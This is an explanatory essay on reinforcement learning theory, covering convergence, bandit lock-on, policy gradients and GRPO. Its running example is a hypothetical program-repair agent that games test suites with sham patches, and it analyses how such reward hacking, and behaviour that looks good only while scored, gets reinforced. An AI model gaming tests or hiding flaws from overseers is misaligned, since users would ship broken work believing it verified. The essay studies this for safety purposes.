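# Whether reinforcing decisions by their outcomes produces the behaviour designers intend

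## The learning loop and three meanings of convergence

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system through the consequences of its decisions. Each outcome is given a numerical score, and the training procedure uses the score to make decisions of that kind more or less likely in future. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook, traces the method from small board-like puzzles to programs that play Atari games and Go, and then to the large language models behind chat assistants. The method is attractive because designers don't have to specify the right decisions in advance, which for many tasks nobody could do. But they can steer the system's behaviour only through the score, and behaviour that scores well may not be what they wanted.

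### The loop

The loop starts with a situation, such as a board position, a user's question or a program with a bug. The system picks an option according to its policy, which gives each option $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in each situation $s$. The outcome is whatever the decision brings about that a judge can observe, and the judge assigns it a number, the reward. The judge may be a person, a model that predicts what a person would say, or an automatic check such as a test suite. A learning rule then shifts the policy toward decisions that were followed by high reward and away from the rest, so the system faces the next situation with a slightly different policy.

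Textbooks usually draw this loop without the judge. In the standard notation, which Bista follows, the system takes action $A_t$ in state $S_t$, and the environment returns both a reward and a new state, $S_t \to A_t \to (R_{t+1}, S_{t+1})$. This suits a video game, where the score is part of the game, but it suits most other uses less well because somebody had to build the judge and may have built it badly.

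The loop differs in two ways from training on labelled examples. A decision changes which situations come up later, so the system partly produces its own training data. And reward may arrive long after the decision that earned it, which is why most methods aim at the return, the sum of later rewards with each step of delay shrinking them by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

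The true value of a result is how good it is by the designers' own aims, whether or not the reward reflects it. Intended behaviour is what the designers would want the system to do if they understood the situation fully. Neither is part of the loop, and the reward is the learning rule's only information about what people want.

Regret measures how well the learning itself goes. It is the total shortfall of the learner against some comparison policy, over all the decisions so far. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of a policy per decision, then after $T$ decisions

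$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( J(\pi_{\text{comparison}}) - J(\pi_t) \big).$$

When regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall shrinks toward zero. Theorists nearly always measure regret in reward, so a learner with no regret may still do something its designers would hate.

### Thorndike's cats and Turing's child machine

The psychologist Edward Thorndike called this idea the law of effect in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). Under this law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a given situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Satisfaction strengthens the connection between the situation and the response, and greater satisfaction strengthens it more.

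Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to keep. He also warned that such states are not the same as states that are good for the animal, and gave overeating and drunkenness as examples. He suspected that learning serves the momentary condition of the nerve cells that do the learning, and serves the whole animal only so far as its constitution makes the two agree. Designers face the same problem a century later, because reward can differ from true value just as satisfaction can differ from the animal's good.

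Alan Turing (1950) applied the principle to machines. He thought that writing a program to imitate an adult mind would take far too much work, so he proposed writing one that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. He thought some simple child machines could learn through reward and punishment. A punishment signal would make the events just before it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal would make the events before it more likely to recur. He added that these definitions do not presuppose that the machine has feelings. He had taught one such machine a few things this way, but his teaching was too unorthodox for him to consider the experiment a real success.

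Turing's reservations about teaching a machine by reward and punishment still hold. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so Turing wanted them to be only part of the teaching, alongside instructions in a language. He expected the teacher to know little about what goes on inside the machine. He also described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, which leaves open whether a satisfied teacher got what he wanted.

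### A program-repair agent

A small example with made-up numbers shows how the two can differ. An agent receives programs that fail their tests. For each one, it can attempt a genuine repair, write a sham patch that makes the tests pass without fixing the fault (for instance, by storing the expected answers), or report honestly that it has not fixed the program. The reward is 1 if the program passes the test suite and 0 otherwise.

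The designers value a working program at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and an honest report at 0.1, since anyone who reads the report at least knows to look at the problem. They value a sham patch that passes at −1, because they will ship a broken program believing it works.

| Decision | Chance that the tests pass | Expected reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine repair | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
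| Sham patch | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Honest report | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The sham patch earns the highest reward and the honest report the lowest, but the designers would rank the genuine repair first and the sham patch last. Over 1,000 programs, an agent that only writes sham patches has zero regret in reward against the best available policy, while an agent that always attempts the genuine repair has a regret of 350. In true value, the first agent scores 1,550 less than the second.

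Better tests would help up to a point. If the suite passed sham patches less than 60% of the time and genuine repairs as often as before, the genuine repair would come first in both rankings. But the honest report would still earn no reward. On a bug so hard that a genuine repair works only 5% of the time, the designers would prefer the report (0.10 against 0.05), while the reward would still favour attempting a fix.

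The measured error in a reward also depends on which policy is being scored. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the misalignment of a policy as the average absolute gap between the assigned reward and the true one, taken over the situations and decisions that the policy produces. In the repair example, the gap is 0 for a genuine repair, 0.10 for a report and 1.90 for a sham patch. An untrained agent that attempts genuine repairs 90% of the time, reports 8% of the time and writes sham patches 2% of the time has an average gap of about 0.05. Someone auditing the reward on that agent's work would find little wrong with it. Once the agent writes only sham patches, the average gap is 1.90, even though the tests have not changed.

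### What "it converges" can mean

People who say that a learning system converges may mean that its policy stops changing, that it settles on the behaviour with the highest reward, or that this behaviour is also the one its designers intended. They often make the third claim without noticing that it goes beyond the second. Convergence theorems, where they apply, cover the policy's stability and its reward, but not whether its behaviour is the intended one.

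A classroom experiment helps distinguish these claims. In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) trained an agent on a five-by-five grid, with the start in one corner and a goal worth +10 in the opposite corner. Two pits end the episode with a reward of −10, and every step gives −0.1. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for each move in each cell and adjusts an estimate after every step. The grid is small enough that Jueng could also compute the best policy exactly and compare it with the learned one. With these rewards, the learned move was among the best in 98.5% of cells on average over ten long runs, and the errors were in cells far from the start that the agent rarely visited.

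Jueng then changed the pit's reward to +5, and in all ten runs the agent learned to walk into a pit. In the exact solution, the goal is worth 6.38 from the start after discounting and a pit four steps away is worth about 4.0, so the reward, which Jueng at first blamed, still favoured the goal. The learned policy was neither intended nor optimal under the reward as written. The pit is close and ends the episode, so the agent kept collecting the pit's reward before it could find the goal. Q-learning that keeps trying every move would find the goal eventually, so the result applies to training of realistic length, here 600 episodes, and not to the limit.

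A policy can also look settled when it is still changing slowly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of training on imperfect rewards, describes how a policy can stall near a poor output. This requires the poor output to start out more likely than the best one and to have a reward between the policy's current average and the best output's reward. Suppose the repair agent's tests now pass only half of all sham patches, so that the genuine repair has the highest reward. An agent that starts with 80% sham patches, 5% genuine repairs and 15% reports earns 0.43 on average. A sham patch earns 0.50, which is above that average, so training may keep producing mostly sham patches for a long time despite the higher reward for genuine repairs. An engineer watching a flat curve could easily mistake this for convergence.

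With the pit at +20, Jueng's agent again walked into a pit in all ten runs, but this time that was optimal under the reward it had. The exact solution also enters a pit, for a return of 16.86. The pit becomes the better destination once its reward exceeds about 7.77. So the policy was stable and earned the highest possible return, but it was not the behaviour the grid's designer intended. The +5 and +20 cases look identical from outside but need opposite remedies, because more exploration and longer training move the agent toward the goal at +5 and make it more reliable at finding the pit at +20.

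Giving a pit a reward of +20 is a crude mistake that nobody would make by accident, but a much smaller error can also produce the wrong behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case with a terminal goal, which the designers value for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which matters only as a step toward it. The terminal goal carries a large reward $M$, but the system can be there only a small fraction of the time. If the reward function gives the instrumental goal as little as $M/20$, the policy with the highest average reward stays at the instrumental goal permanently.

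A policy can keep changing and still do well, so stability is a poor test of whether learning has worked. In Jueng's grid several moves are often equally good, and an agent could switch between them forever without losing any reward. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied larger systems that use a neural network instead of a table, including agents playing Atari games. They found that the preferred action changed in a large fraction of situations within a handful of updates. They think noisy updates to the network are the most likely cause, and they suggest that the churn may help by making the agent try different actions.

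In the remaining case, the agent settles on the intended behaviour without reaching the highest reward. A repair agent that has never discovered sham patches may settle on genuine repairs, earning 0.60 when a sham patch would earn 0.95. It behaves well because its search was incomplete, and a more thorough search would end that behaviour.

### Christiano's argument for optimism

The claims could still all hold at once. In December 2022 Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center, gave a short argument for why they might, in an exchange with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. In his argument, people evaluate a random sample of the system's decisions with help from AI assistants. If this works well enough that any bad action would predictably get a low reward, then as far as the system can predict, the reward ranks actions by how good they are, and training selects a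 system that is trying to produce good ones. Christiano presented this as a simple story and said it would most likely fail because the evaluations were not good enough or because the system earned high reward only as a means to aims of its own.

The sampling step assumes that the decisions people check resemble the ones they do not, and that later retraining can repair any damage from unchecked decisions.

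The approach depends mostly on evaluation. Christiano defined a bad action as one that the system itself knows people would dislike on reflection, so a sham patch for a bug counts but an honest misreading of the bug does not. This demand is narrower than catching every mistake, but in one respect harder, because the judge has to detect whatever the system knows to be wrong. That is why the judge has AI assistants. Alfour doubted that they would keep up. He suggested that supervisors might judge plans reliably one day ahead, and that the system would then learn to plan years ahead and get a bad plan past them. Christiano asked what would teach the planner to see that far without also teaching the supervisor, since he pictured both learning from the same data and sharing one underlying model. Alfour answered that the planner would be trained by reinforcement on harder and harder real-life tasks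 and would pick up its heuristics by interacting with the world. Christiano did not think this explained why the supervisor would miss out on the same gains. But sharing a model does not by itself guarantee that the supervisor's answers draw on everything the planner has learned, and Christiano described that gap as the focus of his own research.

To rank actions by goodness, the scores must put good actions above bad ones and order the good ones correctly. Detecting bad actions and scoring them low is not enough. A test suite that caught every sham patch would score those patches 0, but it would also score the honest report 0.

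Finally, selection assumes that training finds the policy the reward favours, but Jueng's agent with the +5 pit did not find it. Selection also assumes that training produces the motives the designers want. A system that tries to do good work earns the same reward on every scored decision as one that does good work only while somebody is scoring it, so the reward alone does not favour the system the designers want.

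## How the update rule turns good outcomes into repeated decisions

Even when the reward is correct, so that the decision with the highest expected reward is the one the designers want, the learning rule still has to find that decision from results that depend partly on luck. Some natural rules never find it. Others find it only if each result changes the policy by a small enough amount, or only after an extremely long time.

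### Repeat after success, switch after failure

The most literal way to reinforce good outcomes is to repeat a decision that worked and abandon one that failed. Robbins analysed this rule in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), for a player who has two coins of unknown bias and earns a dollar for each head. The player picks the first coin at random, then keeps the same coin after heads and switches coins after tails. Psychologists and game theorists call this rule win-stay, lose-shift.

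Suppose option A succeeds 80% of the time and option B 60%. The player abandons A after 20% of its uses and B after 40% of its uses. Over a long run, the switches from A to B must match the switches from B to A, because nobody can leave A twice without coming back in between. If $x$ is the share of decisions that go to A, then

$$0.2\,x = 0.4\,(1-x), \qquad x = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The player therefore succeeds $\tfrac{2}{3}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.6) = 73.3\%$ of the time. Always choosing A would give 80% and alternating between the two would give 70%, so the rule achieves a third of the possible improvement over alternating.

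For options A and B with success rates $a$ and $b$, Robbins obtained a long-run success rate of $(a+b-2ab)/(2-a-b)$. The split between the options depends only on the ratio of their failure rates. If A fails 1% of the time and B 2%, A gets two thirds of the decisions. On a hard task where A succeeds 20% of the time and B 10%, the failure rates are 80% and 90%, so A gets only 53% of the decisions.

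The player's performance stops improving after a handful of tosses, because the rule uses only the latest result. Each toss multiplies the gap between the current success rate and the long-run one by $a+b-1$, which is 0.4 here. In the worst case, where one coin never lands heads and the other does so 58.6% of the time, Robbins found that the player loses 17.2 cents per toss compared with someone who knows the better coin. Picking one coin at random and keeping it forever can cost 50 cents per toss.

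Robbins also gave a rule that does lead the player to the better coin. The player tries each coin at fixed times, which become increasingly rare, and otherwise uses the coin with the higher average over all past results. The forced trials ensure that a run of bad luck can't make the player abandon the better coin permanently.

### Small shifts and the risk of locking on

A learner can also keep a probability for each option and shift it a little after each result. Mathematical psychologists devised a simple version, called linear reward-inaction, and engineers later arrived at it independently. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing A and $\alpha$ the step size, a number between 0 and 1. Then

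$$p \leftarrow \begin{cases} p + \alpha(1-p) & \text{after a success with A} \\ p - \alpha p & \text{after a success with B} \\ p & \text{after any failure.} \end{cases}$$

The learner chooses A and succeeds with probability $pa$, and chooses B and succeeds with probability $(1-p)b$. The average change in $p$ is therefore

$$pa \cdot \alpha(1-p) \;-\; (1-p)b \cdot \alpha p \;=\; \alpha\,(a-b)\,p(1-p),$$

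which is positive whenever A is the better option. From any starting point between 0 and 1, the policy moves toward A on average.

The variant called linear reward-penalty also learns from failures, moving $p$ away from the chosen option by the same fraction. Its average $p$ settles at $(1-b)/(2-a-b)$, which in the example is two thirds again, whatever the step size. With a step size of 1, this variant is exactly win-stay, lose-shift. The better option fails too, and each of its failures pushes the learner back toward the worse one. In a survey of such schemes, *Learning Automata*, Narendra and Thathachar (1974) stressed how much changes when inaction replaces the penalty. A scheme that only beats random choice becomes one that designers can bring as close to the best average result as they like by choosing a small enough step.

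Reward-inaction can still settle on the wrong option. Once $p$ gets close to 0, the learner almost never chooses A, so A has almost no chance to succeed and raise $p$. Meanwhile, B succeeds 60% of the time, and each success lowers $p$ further. With a step size of 0.1, ten early successes with B and none with A take $p$ from 0.50 to 0.17.

Reward-inaction can settle on a worse option. In the example, with a step size of 0.1, $p$ goes to 1 in about 95% of runs and to 0 in the rest, so its expected value levels off near 0.95. Researchers at first reported that the rule always finds the best option. Narendra and Thathachar traced this error to the inference that the expected value of $p$ must approach 1 because it rises with every decision and cannot exceed 1. The inference fails because a quantity can keep rising and still level off below its upper limit.

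A method that Narendra and Thathachar credit to Norman bounds this risk by placing the probability of locking on between two exponential functions. The table applies the method to success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, starting from $p = 0.5$. The last column gives the time to reach $p = 0.99$ if every change equalled its average.

| Step size | Runs that lock onto the worse option | Decisions to reach 99% |
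|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35–37% | about 45 |
| 0.1 | 4.6–6.0% | about 230 |
| 0.05 | 0.2–0.4% | about 460 |
| 0.01 | fewer than 2 in a trillion | about 2,300 |

Smaller steps help because $p$ can then get close to 0 only if, over a long stretch, B succeeds more often than its success rate would predict, which is very unlikely. They also slow learning, but in this example the risk falls much faster than the learning time rises.

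*When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) analyses a learner that repeatedly chooses between two uncertain options, a problem named after a slot machine with two levers. The paper proves that with any constant step size the learner has a positive chance of settling permanently on the worse option, provided that option sometimes succeeds, and that this chance goes to zero as the step size does. If the steps instead shrink over time, with size $1/(n+1)$ at the $n$th decision, the learner never settles on the worse option, but with steps that shrink more slowly, such as roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, it sometimes does.

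The safe schedule is hardly practical. On the average path, the odds in favour of A grow only in proportion to about $n^{0.2}$ in the example, so reaching 99% would take more than ten billion decisions. *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms* (2015) describes the drawback of the riskier schedules as linear regret, meaning that some fraction of runs loses the difference between the options at every decision forever. Locking on is worse still when success rates drift, because a learner that has settled on one option can no longer switch when another becomes better.

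### The policy gradient with two options

Policy gradient methods, which developers use to train many game-playing systems and language models, replace these hand-made shifts with calculus. The learner stores a number $\theta$, its preference for A over B, and converts it into a probability with the logistic function, the two-option case of what the field calls softmax:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p).$$

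If the options have average rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the expected reward is $J = p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$. Its slope with respect to the preference is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B).$$

Moving $\theta$ in the direction of this slope raises the expected reward. The learner doesn't know $r_A$ or $r_B$, but it can get the right slope on average from single results. In the REINFORCE method, dating from 1992, each reward $R$ changes $\theta$ by $\eta R$ times the derivative of the logarithm of the chosen option's probability, where $\eta$ is the step size. That derivative is $1-p$ for A and $-p$ for B, so the average change is

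$$\eta\,\big[\,p\,r_A(1-p) - (1-p)\,r_B\,p\,\big] = \eta\,p(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B).$$

The learner usually subtracts a baseline from each reward, such as a running average of recent rewards. Rewards above the baseline then strengthen the decision, and rewards below it weaken the decision. If the baseline doesn't depend on the current choice, subtracting it makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update, because the baseline's effects when A is chosen and when B is chosen cancel on average.

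The factor $p(1-p)$ makes learning slow when the policy nearly always picks the same action. When $p$ is close to 0, the learner rarely tries A and so gets little evidence that it is better, and when $p$ is close to 1, the learner rarely tries B and has little left to gain. Near either end, a change in the preference $\theta$ also has little effect on $p$, so $p$ moves even more slowly than $\theta$, at an average speed proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$.

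With a reward difference of 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, the average path to $p=0.5$ takes about 660 decisions from $p=0.1$, about 5,400 from $p=0.01$ and about 51,000 from $p=0.001$. A learner that starts by strongly favouring the wrong option can therefore look settled while it is still improving. The climb from $p=0.5$ to $p=0.99$ also takes about 5,400 decisions, so a policy that chooses the better option half the time still needs a long time to become reliable.

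A modified method, the natural policy gradient, divides out the factor $p(1-p)$, which removes the slowdown in the preference. The preference then rises at a steady rate, and the average path from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 230 decisions instead of 5,400. Reward-inaction with a step size of 0.1 follows the same average path.

The slowdown also affects how a learner divides its effort between situations. A repair agent might fix one kind of bug half the time and another kind 1% of the time. If a teacher labelled the correct repair, the standard update would push toward it with strength roughly $1-p$. The policy gradient's push is weaker by a further factor of $p$, because the agent is rewarded only when it finds the repair. Reward therefore gives half the push of a label on the easier bug and a hundredth on the harder one. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, argues that this imbalance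 compounds, because progress in a situation raises $p$ there and so increases that situation's share of the next update.

Osband tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A small network guessed each digit and learned only whether the guess was right. He compared the ordinary policy gradient with a version that gives extra weight to unlikely guesses that succeed and little weight to unlikely guesses that fail. The new version closed roughly half the gap between the ordinary method and training with labels. It kept its advantage when the network made 100 guesses per image, and in a simulation of 100 separate choice problems it still learned faster when both methods used exact gradients, so sampling noise can't explain the difference. He was testing his own method, and his formal proof uses simplifying assumptions that the network experiments violate. Still, the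 experiments show that a network trained on a correct reward can learn hard cases slowly for reasons that more samples per case won't fix. The weighting changes only the speed of learning, since the policy with the highest reward is the same either way.

### What the theorems guarantee for longer tasks

The best-known guarantee for tasks that take a series of decisions covers Q-learning, the method that Jueng's grid agent used. After taking option $a$ in situation $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in situation $s'$, the learner updates one entry in its table of estimated returns:

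$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges, with probability 1, to the true returns of the best policy. Their theorem requires a finite number of situations and options, bounded rewards and a separate table entry for every pair. The learner must try every option in every situation infinitely often. For each entry, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The first condition lets the learner overcome any bad starting estimate, and the second makes the effect of noise shrink to zero. Steps of $1/n$ satisfy both. Robbins described the same two conditions in his 1952 paper, for a method of finding the treatment intensity that produces a desired average response.

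The proof relies on the discount factor $\gamma$. If every entry in the table is wrong by at most $E$, then the average target for an update is wrong by at most $\gamma E$, because the error enters only through the discounted estimate of the next situation. With enough updates to every entry, the largest error in the table keeps shrinking.

Reward-inaction can lock onto the worse option even with step sizes that are adequate for Q-learning, such as $1/n^{0.7}$, because the policy being adjusted also determines which options the learner tries. The Q-learning theorem instead assumes that every option is tried infinitely often. It also puts no limit on how long convergence takes, so Jueng's agent with the +5 pit doesn't contradict it.

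Policy gradients were harder to analyse, because the expected reward in a multi-step task is not a single smooth hill in the policy's parameters. For years the standard guarantee was only that they reach a point where the slope is zero, which may not be the top. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) were the first to prove that a softmax policy updated using only the gradient converges to the best possible expected return. Their proof assumes a table with one parameter for each option in each situation, exact gradients, small enough steps and starting situations that cover the whole task.

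The theorem gives no rate, and the general form of the gradient suggests why:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;A(s,a).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in situation $s$, and $A(s,a)$, the advantage, is how much better option $a$ is than the policy's average there. A good option has a tiny gradient if its probability is tiny, as in the two-option case, or if the policy seldom reaches the situation.

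Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed how bad this can get. They constructed tasks with at most three options per situation, in which the learner starts with equal probabilities and has exact gradients. The number of updates needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 can be at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}},$$

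where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of situations and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The result requires a long horizon ($\gamma$ above 0.96), many situations and a step size below $(1-\gamma)^2/5$, a range that includes the step sizes in the earlier convergence proofs.

The construction is a chain in which the right choice at one link pays off only after the learner has learned to behave well further along. Until then, the right choice looks worse than its alternatives, and each update correctly lowers its probability. By the time the learner behaves well at the later links, it almost never makes the right choice at the earlier one, and the gradient for that choice has nearly vanished. The number of updates needed to learn each link is at least roughly the number needed two links earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one link takes 1,000 updates, the link two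 places on takes at least about 32,000, the link two places after that 5.6 million, and the next in the sequence 13 billion.

These tasks were designed to be difficult, and the theorem does not imply that learning is as slow on ordinary ones. It also applies only to the plain method. Agarwal and colleagues showed that a penalty on very small probabilities reduces the time to a polynomial in the size of the task. They also proved that the natural policy gradient needs at most $2/\big((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon\big)$ updates to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, regardless of the number of situations. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100, and the method needs at most 20,000 updates to come within 1 of the best. Li and colleagues see the contrast with the plain method as one reason why methods built on the natural gradient, such as proximal policy optimisation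 (PPO), succeed in practice.

But the bounds assume exact gradients, and a real learner has only samples. A proof that the average path leads to the best option does not establish that every run gets there. In the two-option problem, for example, reward-inaction has the same average path as the natural policy gradient. That path always leads to the better option, yet with a step size of 0.1, about one run in twenty ends at the worse one.

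### When estimates share parameters

A table doesn't work for a task with more situations than any computer could list, such as repairing software. A neural network can generalise across situations because it uses the same parameters for all of them, but correcting one estimate therefore changes others. Bista's textbook lists as a practical pitfall the assumption that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks. In 1995, Leemon Baird published the classic counterexample, which doesn't require a neural network.

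In its usual textbook form, the example has seven situations and every reward is 0, so the correct estimate is 0 everywhere. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh situation. The learner has eight adjustable weights. Its estimate is $2w_i + w_8$ for each situation $i$ from 1 to 6, and $w_7 + 2w_8$ for the seventh. The learner can represent the correct estimates by setting all the weights to 0.

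As in Q-learning, each update moves an estimate toward the discounted estimate of the next situation. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, the step size is 0.01, and each round of training updates all seven situations once, using the estimates from the start of the round. If $w_7$ starts at 10 and the other weights start at 1, the first six estimates each start at 3 and the seventh starts at 12.

The target for the first six estimates is $0.99 \times 12 = 11.88$, so their updates raise their own weights and the shared weight $w_8$, which counts double in the seventh estimate. After one round, the first six estimates have risen to 3.89 and the seventh to 13.06. The updates were supposed to close the gap between the target and the first six estimates, but it has grown from 8.88 to 9.04. The growth eventually settles at about 1.7% per round, and after 1,000 rounds all the estimates are around a billion.

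The divergence depends on a combination of three features. If the learner stored each estimate separately in a table, raising the first six would not change the seventh. If it used the returns it observed, all of them 0, its targets would stay at 0. If it trained on the situations that the policy visits, nearly all its updates would be in the seventh situation, where they shrink the estimate toward 0. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that evaluating a fixed policy on its own experience converges when the estimates are linear in their weights, as they are here.

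Engineers reduce the danger with practical measures such as a target network, an older copy of the learner's network that supplies the targets. This keeps the targets fixed for a while instead of letting them move with every update. It often works, but it gives no general guarantee that training will converge.

A policy gradient that uses observed returns avoids this feedback loop because it doesn't build its targets from its own estimates. By a standard result, training a neural network this way approaches a point where the gradient is zero, provided the policy is smooth enough, the gradient estimates are unbiased and the step sizes are suitable. That point may still be a poor policy. The theorem that guarantees convergence to a global optimum for tabular policies doesn't rule this out, because a network can't adjust each probability separately.

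Agarwal and colleagues also proved results for policies that may be unable to represent the best behaviour, including some neural ones. Their bound on the final shortfall has three parts. One shrinks with more updates and another with more data. The third comes from what the learner's functions cannot fit, and more training of the same kind doesn't remove it. In the worst case, this part grows with the mismatch between the situations in training and those that the best policy would visit. Other theorists have proved global convergence for certain very wide, shallow networks under special assumptions. None of these results shows that a large language model, trained for a limited time on sampled outcomes, ends up with the highest-reward policy available to it. The reason to expect high reward from such training is that it has often produced it in practice.

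### Policy gradients and human practice

People also improve by trial and error, and *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning* (Haith, 2026) suggests that the policy gradient describes some of this improvement well. The paper models each movement as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution of motor commands. The centre of the distribution moves toward attempts that go better than the recent average and away from those that go worse. The same rule adjusts the spread, so the model can also learn to be more consistent.

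One comparison of the model with human players used data from a virtual skittles game, in which players choose the angle and speed at which they release a ball on a string. The human players first shifted their average throw toward a better region, then gradually made their throws less variable. The model did nearly the same, but its average throw improved more slowly, probably because it started from a random policy and the players did not.

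In another task, 13 people used both hands to steer a cursor under an unfamiliar mapping, in which moving the left hand forward and back moved the cursor sideways. Starting from random settings, the model needed about 1,000 trials to match the participants' initial accuracy. Haith then started simulated learners from each participant's early behaviour, estimated from the first 120 trials, and the simulated learners improved much as the participants had. Most of the participants' improvement came from reduced variability, which older theories based on correcting errors do not explain.

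The pattern of improvement is better evidence than its speed, because Haith chose the model's learning rates to roughly match the human timescale. The fit also doesn't show that the brain computes a policy gradient, since another rule that shifts the average and reduces the spread might produce similar curves. In an assessment published with the study, the editors called its evidence convincing across three sets of experimental data, but judged that the framework falls short of a general theory because Haith had not made clear under what conditions it offers unique explanations or predictions.

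## Which decisions get tried

A learner that works from sampled results can strengthen only the decisions it has made. A repair agent is never rewarded for a sham patch it doesn't write or a correct fix it doesn't find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that policy gradient methods for language models learn only from outputs that the current model generates. Training on worked examples avoids this limit because the examples can include answers the system would never have produced.

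What a system can learn from rewards depends on its starting policy and on exploration, meaning how often it tries options other than the one that currently looks best. Language models explore mostly by drawing each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so several attempts to fix the same bug can use quite different approaches.

### Groups that all pass or all fail

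Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models with automatic checks, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the rewards. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If one attempt out of eight passes the tests, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. If four pass, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

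When each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of $n$ attempts gives no signal with probability $p^n + (1-p)^n$. For groups of eight, this is under 1% on a problem the model solves half the time, 43% on one it solves 10% of the time, and 92% on one it solves 1% of the time. The last two figures also apply to problems it fails 10% or 1% of the time. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems of medium difficulty.

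Comparing attempts within a group also affects where a shortcut gets reinforced. On an easy bug, where every genuine repair passes, a sham patch that passes gets the same reward as the other seven attempts, so it isn't reinforced. On a bug too hard for the agent, a sham patch may be the only attempt that passes, and it then gets an advantage of 2.65. An honest report in the same group gets −0.38, although the designers would have preferred it.

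### How a rare shortcut takes over

A shortcut can start out very rare and still take over. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every option $i$ by $e^{0.1\,r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the option's expected reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is the natural policy gradient from the previous section, with exact rewards. The rescaling cancels out when comparing two options, so the odds of a sham patch against a genuine repair change at each update by a factor of

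$$e^{0.1 \times (0.95 - 0.60)} = e^{0.035} \approx 1.036.$$

If there is one sham patch for every 10,000 genuine repairs at the start, the two become equally common after $\ln(10{,}000)/0.035 \approx 263$ updates. At update 132, genuine repairs still outnumber sham patches 100 to 1, and an engineer reading a sample of the agent's work could easily miss the sham ones. By update 395, sham patches outnumber genuine repairs 100 to 1.

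Making the shortcut rarer at the start delays the crossover only a little, because the time grows with the logarithm of the odds. Even with starting odds of 1 to a billion, the crossover comes at update 592. Narrowing the reward gap helps more. If better tests passed sham patches only 65% of the time, the crossover would take about 1,840 updates from starting odds of 1 to 10,000. If they passed sham patches less than 60% of the time, the sham patches would become rarer instead.

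The ordinary policy gradient is far slower, because it changes an option's preference less when that option is less probable. With a separate preference for each option, the same step size and only these two options, it would need about 143,000 updates on average to make them equally likely. So a developer can't predict from the reward gap alone how long one option will take to overtake the other.

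### Whether a rare decision turns up at all

The 263 updates assume that the learner knows what sham patches earn even while it hardly writes any. In practice it has to stumble on one first. If a decision has probability $q$ in each episode (one complete attempt at a task), the chance that $N$ episodes contain at least one example is

$$1-(1-q)^N \approx 1-e^{-qN}.$$

If sham patches occur in 1 in 10,000 episodes, a batch of 1,000 episodes has about a 10% chance of containing one, so the first should appear within a dozen or so batches. If they occur in 1 in a billion, even a million episodes will almost certainly contain none, so there will be no sham patch to reinforce. In general, the decision's rate per episode, $q$, times the number of episodes, $N$, has to reach about 1 before the decision is likely to be tried.

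Longer training raises $N$. More capable models often raise $q$, sometimes enormously, because complicated behaviour is made of simpler steps. Suppose a shortcut takes nine steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the shortcut once in a billion tries. If training on ordinary tasks raises each step to 50%, the rate becomes 1 in 512, even though nobody rewarded the shortcut itself. The same arithmetic applies to a difficult but honest repair, so longer training and more capable models make both good and bad behaviour more likely to be tried.

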